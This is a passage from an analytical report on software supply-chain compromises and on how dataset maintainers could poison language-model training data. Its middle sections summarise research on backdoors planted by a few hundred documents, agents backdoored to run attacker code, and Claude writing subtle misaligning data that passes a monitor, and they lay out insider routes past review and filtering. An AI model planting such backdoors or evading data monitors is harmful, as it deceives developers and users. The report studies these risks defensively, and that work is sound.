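Later in the year, attackers made similar approaches to maintainers of crates, which are packages for the Rust programming language. On 17 September, *Be alert* (Harvey, 2026), a notice from the team that runs the crate index, warned of an ongoing campaign against members of the Rust project and owners of popular crates. The attackers set up a video call about an appealing prospect, such as a job or a contract. During the call, they tried to get the target to install a supposedly missing audio component or run a command.

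The attackers in the Rust campaign created profiles for new companies, with plausible LinkedIn pages, whereas Saayman's attackers had copied a real company. A copied company has a real history that holds up in a quick search, but the target can also check with the real company, which isn't possible when the company is invented. Harvey advises maintainers to set up the call themselves, on a platform they already use. That way, they don't have to judge the company.

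Four weeks before Harvey's notice, which names no victim, an attacker published malicious versions of arrayref, a popular crate, and two other crates by the same author. Goregaokar (2026) writes in *Supply chain attack on arrayref* that the attacker had probably compromised the owner's computer or login details. The attacker also withdrew the most recent good versions, which would steer new users towards the malicious ones. The Rust team learned of the attack from a report about a malicious crate that the new versions depended on. The malicious versions were online for 86 to 107 minutes.

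There is little evidence connecting the two events. In *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls*, Kovacs (2026) considers it unclear whether the calls belong to an earlier campaign against Rust, though the methods match North Korea's.

### AI developers' tools among the victims

Mastra is a set of JavaScript packages for building AI agents, programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks. On 17 June 2026 an attacker used one maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of more than 140 Mastra packages. Together the packages had over 1.1 million downloads a week, according to *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026). As with Axios, the attacker added a malicious package to the list of other packages they install. The attacker had published a harmless version of it the day before.

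Accounts of how attackers gained access to Mastra's npm packages conflict. Snyk's *A forgotten contributor account compromised the entire Mastra npm package scope* says they used the account of a former contributor whose access nobody had revoked. Mastra says the account belonged to a current employee, according to Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*. In Mastra's version, someone had taken over the LinkedIn account of one of the employee's contacts, and the employee encountered a suspicious link during a call. Mastra is in a better position to know who works for it, but it might also prefer this version because the other implies that it forgot to remove an old account.

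Microsoft (2026) noticed the attack because someone had published the new version of the main package by hand, using an anonymous email service, while an automated process had published every earlier version. Its monitoring picked up the release eight minutes after it appeared. Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet.

The malware searched each victim's browser for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, which suggests that the attackers didn't choose Mastra for its connection to AI. Sapphire Sleet may see AI developers simply as people with valuable computers. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the group tried to change how a model behaves.

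The next case is closer to the systems that publish models and datasets. The company MemTensor develops MemOS, an open-source framework that gives language models and agents a memory (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*). On 23 September 2026, malicious versions appeared on npm and on PyPI, the equivalent index for Python. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, dates the attack to between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC and says that the attacker added the code to MemTensor's repository from a maintainer's GitHub account.

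How the attacker took that account is not publicly known. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) says the attackers reportedly obtained publishing tokens through the project's automated release system. Both reports could be right, because someone who can change a repository can often change what its release system does. Neither report shows that the attacker deceived anyone, so on current evidence MemOS is a case of account takeover but not of social engineering.

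The malware collected many kinds of access token, including Hugging Face tokens, which can give attackers the authority to alter models and datasets. The attackers were hunting for credentials in general, and none of these reports describe anyone using the malware to tamper with models or datasets.

Attackers have also compromised other AI tools. Larsen and colleagues mention that in March 2026 a separate criminal group poisoned packages associated with LiteLLM, which passes programs' requests on to language models. In October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported password-stealing malware in a release from the company Tensorlake. It is unclear whether the attackers deceived a maintainer in either case.

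### How the routes compare

Valsorda collected 18 compromises of open-source software from 2024 and 2025 and looked at how each attacker first got access. Five began with phishing, although one of those campaigns may have caught nobody. In another five, attackers exploited badly configured automation that ran an outsider's commands with the project's own permissions, so they didn't need to deceive anyone. One of these hit Ultralytics, a popular library for image recognition. Most of the rest involved stolen or exposed tokens. Only XZ Utils and polyfill.io were definitely cases of a project handing control to an attacker, and only XZ Utils involved a long campaign.

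The list is incomplete. For example, it omits the attack on "is" and ends before the attack on Axios. But the attacks of 2026 have mostly been quick takeovers. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), writing for Google in July, describe several years of growth in attacks through open-source repositories. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon blames a North Korean group for the recent surge.

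The table sets the main cases side by side. A dash marks a detail that the accounts above do not give.

| Case | Route | Time invested | What the attacker made people believe | How others noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | Long infiltration | More than two years | Jia Tan was an honest colleague | An outsider investigated slow logins |
| event-stream, 2018 | Ownership transfer | – | Right9ctrl wanted to improve the package | – |
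| "is", July 2025 | Account takeover, then a false request | – | Npm had removed a former maintainer by mistake | – |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | Account takeover by phishing | At least three days | The email came from npm | – |
| Axios, March 2026 | Account takeover through a staged meeting | About two weeks | A company founder wanted to talk | Outsiders detected the new version within about 40 minutes |
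| Mastra, June 2026 | Account takeover, reportedly through a LinkedIn contact | – | The contact was genuine | Microsoft saw that someone had published by hand |
| arrayref, August 2026 | Account takeover, method unknown | – | – | Someone reported a malicious crate that it depended on |
| MemOS, September 2026 | Account takeover, method unknown | – | – | – |

Account takeover is quick and common, but few long infiltrations have been proven. An attacker who wants passwords or cryptocurrency has little reason to spend two years on what two weeks of deception can achieve, especially when a few hours of access are enough.

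Part of the difference may be that takeovers are easier to notice. A takeover produces a release that the real maintainer did not make, and security companies now watch npm for such releases, whereas an infiltrator's releases are expected. Neither Valsorda's list nor anyone else's includes infiltrators who are still waiting or whose changes nobody has recognised as malicious, so the true number of long infiltrations could be higher than one.

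Tampering with a dataset may not be detected as quickly either. Outsiders caught the Axios and Mastra releases quickly in part because the new versions installed an unfamiliar program, which an edit to a dataset's text would not do.

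## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

An attacker with a maintainer's authority over a dataset can rewrite its text, but a language model learns from so many documents that altering a few usually makes no difference. How useful that authority is therefore depends on how much text the attacker has to alter, which researchers have measured by poisoning their own models.

The amount needed differs between pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge, general collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

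### The 250-document experiment

Earlier pretraining experiments poisoned a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead used a fixed number of poisoned documents. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. At the standard ratio, the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data and ran every combination three times.

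The backdoor was very simple. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. Larger models learned the backdoor at roughly the same stage of training as smaller ones, even though they had been trained on far more clean text by then.

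Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a different model, with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

### Counts and percentages

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, about as much text as three novels. The table compares that amount with what an attacker would need if the attack required poisoning 0.1% of the data.

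| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Real collections can be larger still. At roughly four characters per token, 420,000 tokens take up 1.7 megabytes. The eight-terabyte Common Pile is nearly five million times that size.

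If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, larger collections would be harder to poison. A dishonest maintainer would have to add 155,000 documents to affect the largest model in the table, and colleagues might wonder where they came from. Someone who looked after only one of the Common Pile's 30 sources might not control enough text. Needing only a fixed number of documents removes both obstacles, because 250 documents could fit into one routine update. They would also keep their effect when a company mixed the dataset into a much larger one, as long as the company didn't filter them out.

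Needing few poisoned documents helps outsiders too, since anyone can put 250 pages on the web. But an outsider depends on web crawlers collecting the pages and on the dataset's compilers keeping them, while a maintainer can check that the documents are in the published version.

Percentages still matter for some kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted text affects a model's general quality, with no trigger involved. They pretrained matched pairs of models, one on clean data and one on data in which a share ε of the tokens was corrupt. Then they compared the perplexity P that each assigned to clean text, where lower is better. The relative loss of quality, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

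$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{k}$$

C and k vary with the model's size and how long it is trained. Halder and colleagues prove that k would normally be 2 if training responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The values of k they measured were not whole numbers, which they suggest is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, though this is still a hypothesis for real language models. Because the formula depends on the poisoned share, a fixed 250 documents should do less general damage as the collection grows.

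The difference probably arises because clean text doesn't include the secret trigger, so it doesn't contradict the backdoor. Billions of correct sentences, however, counteract corrupted grammar or facts. By the same reasoning, teaching a model a false claim about a well-known subject should take much more poison than teaching it one about an obscure subject, though none of these experiments tested that. A maintainer who inserted a few hundred poisoned documents could not ruin a large model but might be able to give it a narrow, hidden flaw.

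### More harmful behaviour

An attacker would probably want something more useful than gibberish. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. This backdoor is more dangerous, but it may also be easy to learn, because the model can already answer such requests and only has to stop refusing.

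In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder attack, a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that work by typing commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if it obeyed the attacker at least once. This is a generous measure of the attack's success, although a deployed agent might well encounter the trigger many times.

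With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest agent obeyed on 92.7% of requests when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's own request, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to put in the agent's input. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a routine check of their abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

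In this experiment, 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the success rate was 1.4%, compared with 20% in a similar run with the full amount. Those 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

The comparison is rough because the 1.4% comes from a single training run, and the agent had been through several further stages of training that Souly's pretrained models had not. Still, the figure of 250 documents is for one simple backdoor, and an attacker who wants an agent to take a particular action may need hundreds or thousands of times as many. Hu and colleagues' attack also used a fixed command that the model could memorise. They leave open whether poison could plant a flexible goal, such as adding a different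 security flaw to each program the model writes, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether the number of documents needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour.

### Data that looks harmless

Poisoned examples can teach a behaviour without showing it. Anthropic's researchers told Claude, the company's AI model, to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions. The data also had to pass an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*).

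The test deliberately favoured the attacker. Claude could practise against the monitor, which a real attacker might not be able to do, and the monitor is only one of the company's several defences. But a maintainer of an open dataset may know exactly which checks the project runs, and could practise against them.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. In one case, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks under an instruction that asked it to cheat. A model trained on 970 of these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced four-fifths of the examples with honest answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction, leaving about 194 poisoned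 examples, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the normal instruction the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a test without the cheating instruction would have missed the change.

Their explanation is that the model can't tell which feature of the poisoned examples goes with the bad behaviour. The type of task and the trigger always appear together, and the model tends to attribute the behaviour to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples of the same task rule that out, leaving the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

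$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. But with only 250 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 0.14, however much clean data is added.

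These values roughly match another of their experiments, in which the poison was 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, from a model instructed to answer only in German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the trigger and on none of the others. It needed at least about 500 poisoned lists to learn this behaviour. The formula doesn't fit every case, since one model learned the behaviour from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

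It is therefore risky to assume a contribution is safe because a model trained on it alone shows nothing wrong. In the cheating experiment, however, replacing the matching clean examples with general instructions reduced the rate to 9.7%, and replacing them with maths problems reduced it to 6.0%, no higher than with the poison alone. Clarke and colleagues used small models and mostly fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the varied text in a pretraining collection would have the same effect.

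### Does later training remove the poison?

A company that pretrains a model on a public dataset will train it further before releasing it, usually on data that outsiders can't change. The further training could weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the German-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They didn't test whether their 250-document backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they considered earlier findings on the question inconclusive.

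Hu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor in their agents survived three further stages of clean training. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The backdoor had been much weaker straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the agent's conversation format. The first stage of clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor began to work. A company that tested the model only before fine-tuning could have missed it.

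Training on clean data can also hide a problem without removing it. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work in which standard remedies, such as further training on helpful and harmless examples, stopped models from misbehaving on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor, but the best evidence that backdoors persist comes from small models trained on a large amount of poisoned data. Commercial developers train for longer and on more varied material. Many also add a stage of training on high-quality text after pretraining, and Hu and colleagues don't know how that would affect a backdoor.

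### Would filtering catch it?

Compilers of pretraining data throw away a lot of text. Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training data. Each document was partly random gibberish, so an ordinary quality filter might well have removed it. They showed what happens if 250 documents get through, but not how many an attacker would have to submit to get that many through.

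*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a method for estimating how much planted text survives web crawling and subsequent filtering. It examines text that outsiders post in public discussion areas of websites and concludes that this is a feasible way to reach pretraining data. Because filtering removes some of this text, outsiders have to post extra copies. Filtering is less of an obstacle to a maintainer who can add documents after the project has filtered its data, although a company that downloads the dataset may filter it again.

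Hu and colleagues' poison would be harder to filter than gibberish because their most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing. A filter would also have to catch nearly all of the documents, since so few are enough. If it removed 90% of 2,500 documents, 250 would remain.

### Larger models

The most capable commercial models are much bigger than those in the pretraining experiments, but the evidence so far gives little reason to think that size protects them. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge text containing a chosen phrase. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack's success rate with the more effective trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in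 the next and 92.7% in the largest.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data and found that larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. Their three scenarios were a user who deliberately fine-tunes a model for harm, a company that curates its data carelessly, and an attacker who contaminates the data on purpose. The third scenario is closest to that of a dishonest maintainer.

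The trend isn't universal. After five rounds of training, it was statistically significant for two of the datasets, one containing harmful questions and answers and the other designed to change the model's opinion of a subject. In the Gemma-2 family, the larger versions were probably less susceptible. If that result is confirmed, it might help developers make large models more resistant.

Bigger models may be better at learning from a few examples, which would offset the extra clean text they read. That would explain why Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size. It is unknown whether this balance holds for much larger training sets. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, 250 of their documents would account for one token in 24 million, a far smaller share than any they tested.

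### Small fine-tuning sets

Much of the uncertainty about pretraining matters less for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller. If 250 examples were poisoned, they would make up 2.5% of a set of 10,000 and more than a quarter of a set of 970, the size that Clarke and colleagues used for the cheating experiment. One maintainer might have written or approved most of a set that small.

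Researchers disagree about whether the number of poisoned examples or their percentage of the dataset matters more. Souly and colleagues found that the number does. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that the percentage mattered more for an attack that made a model more favorable toward one subject whenever a prompt mentioned another. Using 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as using 4,000 with 6,000. That comparison alone doesn't settle the question, since 2,000 may already have been more than enough. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that both matter, because the same percentage could produce a strong backdoor with a large dataset and none with a small one.

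A maintainer of a fine-tuning set hardly needs to know whether the count or the percentage of poisoned examples matters more, because they can make both high. Their main disadvantage is that other people can read the whole set. A careful colleague could read 970 examples in a few days and would probably notice crude poison, such as harmful answers to harmful questions. But the same colleague could read every number list that taught a model to answer in German and find nothing wrong.

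## How could a trusted insider poison a public dataset?

An attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned documents still has to get them into a dataset, and the opportunities depend on how people build it. Dolma 3 is a useful example because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, has published the data and the tools for making it. Ai2 built Dolma 3 to train its Olmo 3 language models and described the work in the models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

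Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with Dolma 3, so any claim about what a dishonest insider could have done is an inference from an account of honest work. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists insiders among the people who could plausibly poison public data, but none of its four main cases involves a dishonest maintainer.

### Choosing the sources

Ai2's researchers chose the sources for the main stage of training. They prepared the web pages and academic PDFs themselves and took the rest from existing datasets. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, holds only the web pages and PDFs, and it links to other repositories for the remaining four sources. The last column of the table shows the amount of each source in the training mix divided by the amount available. A figure above 1 means the model was trained on the average document from that source more than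 once.

| Source | Who controls the linked copy | Share of training mix | Average repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Ai2 | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | Ai2 | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code (Stack-Edu) | Hugging Face | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | Hugging Face | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | Together AI | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Ai2 | 0.04% | 0.7 |

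People at Hugging Face therefore controlled the sources of more than 9% of the text used to train the model, and Ai2 repeated their two datasets more than any others. Someone with write access to FineMath could have altered it before Ai2 copied it, without contacting Ai2.

Some of the text had passed through several groups before Ai2 used it. Together AI collected the arXiv papers for its RedPajama dataset. The compilers of another dataset, Proof-Pile-2, copied them from RedPajama, and Ai2 copied them from Proof-Pile-2. Ai2 also reused web text that a project called DCLM had extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. An insider in any of these groups could have changed the text. Comparing it with the original papers or web pages would reveal the change, but only if someone thought to do so.

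Ai2 documents this stage well, listing every source with its size. However, most of the links lead to a repository rather than a fixed version of it, so anyone who rebuilds Dolma 3 later will get whatever the repositories contain by then.

The Common Pile's researchers made more of their choices by hand. According to *The Common Pile v0.1*, they selected more than 2,000 YouTube channels to transcribe and checked the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most text. They were looking for copyright problems. A colleague reviewing the channels for the same purpose could confirm that a licence was genuine and still miss something odd in the transcripts.

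### Filtering

Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, language and similar features cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The researchers who write the filters decide what stays, but colleagues can review the rules because they are ordinary code. A dishonest insider could loosen a rule or exempt certain websites, but this would be a clumsy way to plant particular documents. Removing duplicates also hinders an attacker, because it reduces many copies of a poisoned page to one.

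Adding documents after the filters have run would be more effective. Between stages, the data is stored in intermediate files that outsiders don't see, so outsiders have to rely on the organisation's controls over who can change those files. Projects often keep no history of them. Hugging Face (2026) offers storage without version history for such files because they "rarely need version control". This is a sensible way to save space, but if a project kept only the latest copy, nobody could later find out at which stage a document was added.

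The PDFs would be especially hard for an outsider to check. Ai2 gathered 238 million of them with its own crawler, converted them to text with its own AI tool and used other models to remove private information. No independent copy of that collection exists, and repeating the process would probably produce slightly different text.

### Scoring and mixing

Ai2 next scored the quality of each web document with a simple classifier it had trained to tell examples of good text from ordinary web text. It used the scores to decide how often each page would appear in the training data. The report's illustration leaves out the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and includes the highest-scoring 5% seven times.

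The examples of good text came from four main datasets, including OpenHermes-2.5. *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5* (Willison, 2024) describes it as over a million examples that a developer known as Teknium gathered from various sources. Teknium's selection therefore helped determine which of 9.7 billion web pages counted as good. The influence is indirect, since the classifier learns only broad patterns of wording and the other datasets dilute it. But it would be difficult to reverse, because deleting OpenHermes would not change the scores the classifier had already given.

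To choose the proportions of the mix, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixes and calculated which mix should do best on a set of tests. The new balance of web topics improved the average result but slightly worsened results on 13 of 54 tasks. When the researchers gave more weight to mathematics or coding tests, the calculation produced a different mix. An insider could therefore influence the mix by arguing for particular tests, which is a normal part of a researcher's job.

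The Common Pile's researchers tested their larger sources but assumed that the smaller ones were of high quality. They repeated these smaller sources six times in a training run of a trillion tokens. A maintainer who poisoned one of them would have benefited from this assumption without having to persuade anybody.

Ai2 tested individual datasets more thoroughly for a later stage of training, which used 100 billion tokens of especially useful text. In the standard test, it trained a model on five billion tokens from a candidate dataset and five billion from the web, then compared it with a model trained only on web text. Ai2 evaluated 25 mathematics sources in 80 such runs and kept five of them.

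These runs resemble software tests, but they measure only whether a dataset makes the model better at known tasks. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. A backdoored dataset of excellent mathematics problems might be accepted on merit, much as Jia Tan's early patches were.

### Release

Finally, someone with write access uploads the files. Ai2 says its published mixes are "reconstructions" of the data used to train its models. This is more than most developers provide, but outsiders have to trust that the reconstructions are accurate. A dishonest insider could poison the copy used for training and publish a clean one, or do the reverse and harm only the people who download it. The XZ attacker exploited a similar gap between the public repository and the release archive.

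A repository's history may not cover the data. Ai2's *dolma*, the repository of the original Dolma dataset, shows 42 changes by three contributors, but it is only 1.39 megabytes. It contains lists of links and a loading script, while the text is stored elsewhere. If someone replaced a linked file, the repository's history would not change. Users could notice only if they had an older copy or a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents.

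Maintainers can also erase a repository's history, as FineWeb-2's maintainers did. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* suggests merging all past changes into one when the history grows too long or takes up too much space, and warns that this is irreversible. A reply in the company's forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* describes this as a tool for expert users and adds that repositories are "meant to version data and keep the history". Still, an insider who merged a large dataset's history this way would not look suspicious.

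### Reviewing data and reviewing code

A reviewer can read a code change line by line. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, data files on the platform are usually large and binary, so people can't read them directly. But anyone can convert a text dataset into readable form, which was not possible with the test files in XZ Utils.

Poisoned text is hard to find by reading because the datasets are so large. Suppose an insider had hidden 250 poisoned documents among the 3.87 billion in Dolma 3's main training mix. A reviewer reading documents at random would have to read about 10.7 million to have an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. At a minute each, that would take roughly 90 years of full-time work, and the reviewer might not recognise the document as poison. Searching by computer is much faster but requires some idea of what to look for. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably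 effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, expect that an engineer inspecting a large image collection by hand would miss a small manipulation, though they know of no study that tested this.

The weak point of the XZ attack was its altered build script, which a reviewer could have read. Poisoned text needs no such script because it takes effect through the same training process as the rest of the data, so reading all of a project's code would not reveal it.

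Code also has a purpose that a test can check. A compression program must return exactly the file the user put in. No such rule defines what a collection of web pages should contain, and even an honest improvement makes some results worse, as Ai2's mixing experiments showed. A maintainer who replaces two million rows can say the new ones are better, and colleagues may have only an average score to judge that claim by.

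Poisoned data also takes longer to discover than a software backdoor. Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor within five weeks of its release. A company might train on a poisoned dataset months after downloading it, and its users might notice strange behaviour months after that. The company would then have to work out which of many datasets had caused it.

A computer can compare two versions of a dataset and list every row that changed. This works well for small corrections, but it helps much less when a project improves its filters and reruns them, because much of the dataset may change at once.

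Esfandiari and colleagues propose a statistical comparison instead. They prove that effective poisoning must leave a detectable difference from clean data, and their test performed well on labelled image datasets. However, the proof guarantees only that the test does better than guessing, and the test requires a version of the data known to be clean. Such a version may not exist if the dishonest maintainer has been there from the start.

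### How many people maintain a dataset?

Most public datasets seem to have one maintainer. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, examined 65,761 dataset repositories on Hugging Face in October 2023. In at least three-quarters of them, no more than one person had ever changed the files, although one repository had 100 contributors. Model repositories are similar. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found an average of 1.18 authors per repository.

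These figures are weak evidence about the datasets an attacker would want. About 70% of the repositories had no downloads, and many were probably abandoned experiments. Nobody appears to have published a count of active maintainers for the most widely used datasets. Counting contributors would miss people who have write access but don't use it, and people who prepare data that a colleague uploads.

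There is better evidence that datasets lose their maintainers. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) argues that a dataset's creators usually have to do all the upkeep, and that no institution takes over when students graduate and grants end. Download links then break and errors go uncorrected. The article is about data for self-driving cars, but the same pressures exist in any field where students produce datasets. A stranger who offered to take over such a project would probably be welcome, as right9ctrl was at event-stream.

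According to the same article, researchers respond to this neglect by using the same few datasets with institutional support. The most popular datasets are therefore less likely to depend on one exhausted volunteer, but write access to them is more valuable.

### Volunteers and contributed datasets

Dolma 3 is mainly the work of an institute's staff, so an attacker might have to get a job there to join the team. Other projects are open to volunteers. Osborne and colleagues recount that more than 1,000 people from over 70 countries helped build the language model BLOOM and its training dataset, ROOTS. People join such efforts to learn new skills, publish research or give something back. An attacker who worked hard for a good reputation would look like many of the honest volunteers.

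Volunteers can also supply an important source without joining the project that uses it. In July 2024 the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange stopped publishing its archives on the Internet Archive, a public digital library, and its new official export left out some content. The Common Pile therefore relied mainly on copies that community members had uploaded, with missing questions filled in from the last official archives. For many smaller wikis, it used unofficial copies made by the volunteer group WikiTeam. The people who made these copies could have altered them.

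Some projects accept contributions with little checking. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset from Jasper Research, states that the project has no formal process for validating community contributions, though its maintainers review significant derived datasets before linking to them from the main page. Many other projects probably work similarly without saying so.

In other cases, the dataset itself earns the reputation. OpenDataArena ranks training datasets on a leaderboard, and its researchers built two mixtures, of about 100,000 and 500,000 examples, from the top entries. They assumed that these datasets "inherently possess a baseline level of quality control" (*Closing the Data Loop*, 2026), so their initial processing concentrated on removing duplicates and overlap with the tests they planned to use. An attacker could get data into mixtures built this way by publishing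 a dataset that ranked highly, without befriending any maintainers.

### Copies and derived datasets

If a maintainer or the hub discovered poison in a release, they could delete it, but they would have no control over other people's copies. NousResearch's *Dolma* collection lists versions of Dolma that another user cut to several sizes. Some of these are converted into tokens for a particular family of models, so anyone who opened the files would see numbers instead of text. *OpenHermes 2.5* is also a copy, of Teknium's dataset, under a different account.

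Old versions can also survive in the original repository. MONET's maintainers keep theirs available so that researchers can repeat earlier experiments, but they correct and remove data only in the latest version. Fixing a program to one version is good protection against a malicious update, but developers who had fixed theirs to a poisoned version would continue to receive it.

The Pile, an earlier training dataset, shows how little a takedown may achieve. Copyright complaints led to its removal, yet the Common Pile's researchers later trained a comparison model on it. (EleutherAI, the group behind the Pile, also worked on the Common Pile, so this may have been its own copy.)

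Derived datasets are harder to trace than copies because they contain only part of the original, often in a new form. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the arXiv papers in RedPajama reached OLMo 2 through the earlier Dolma dataset. Olmo 3 also uses papers from RedPajama, as well as all 10.7 billion tokens of an OLMo 2 mathematics collection, which Ai2 changed only to remove overlap with test questions. A poisoned file in either source could therefore have affected two generations of models. Ai2 invites outsiders to extend this chain by swapping in their own data during training or building on its unfinished models.

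Poison might even spread to models that never train on the original text. Developers often train new models on the output of existing ones, and Esfandiari and colleagues warn that this can pass poison from one model to the next. Much of the text in Olmo 3's later training came from other companies' models, including Qwen and Gemini.

Maintainers would struggle to find and warn everyone affected. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which developers disclosed the training datasets for only 14%. Ai2's documentation is unusually thorough, so a bad file would be easier to trace through its models than through most others.

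### Where the comparison with software fails

Linux distributions packaged XZ Utils almost as they received it, but a large AI developer changes most of the data it downloads. For its later stage of training, Ai2 took only about 1% of a huge collection of questions and answers from Nemotron, a dataset made by other developers. If an attacker had spread 250 poisoned documents evenly through that collection, about three would have reached the model. Ai2 repeated the FineMath data, so 250 poisoned documents there would have appeared more than 1,000 times in total during training. The attacker could not have known beforehand whether Ai2 would cut a dataset down or repeat it.

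Developers may also rewrite the text. Ai2 created another dataset by having a Qwen model rephrase some of FineMath's best pages. Rewriting would probably destroy a backdoor that depended on an exact phrase, but a false claim could remain.

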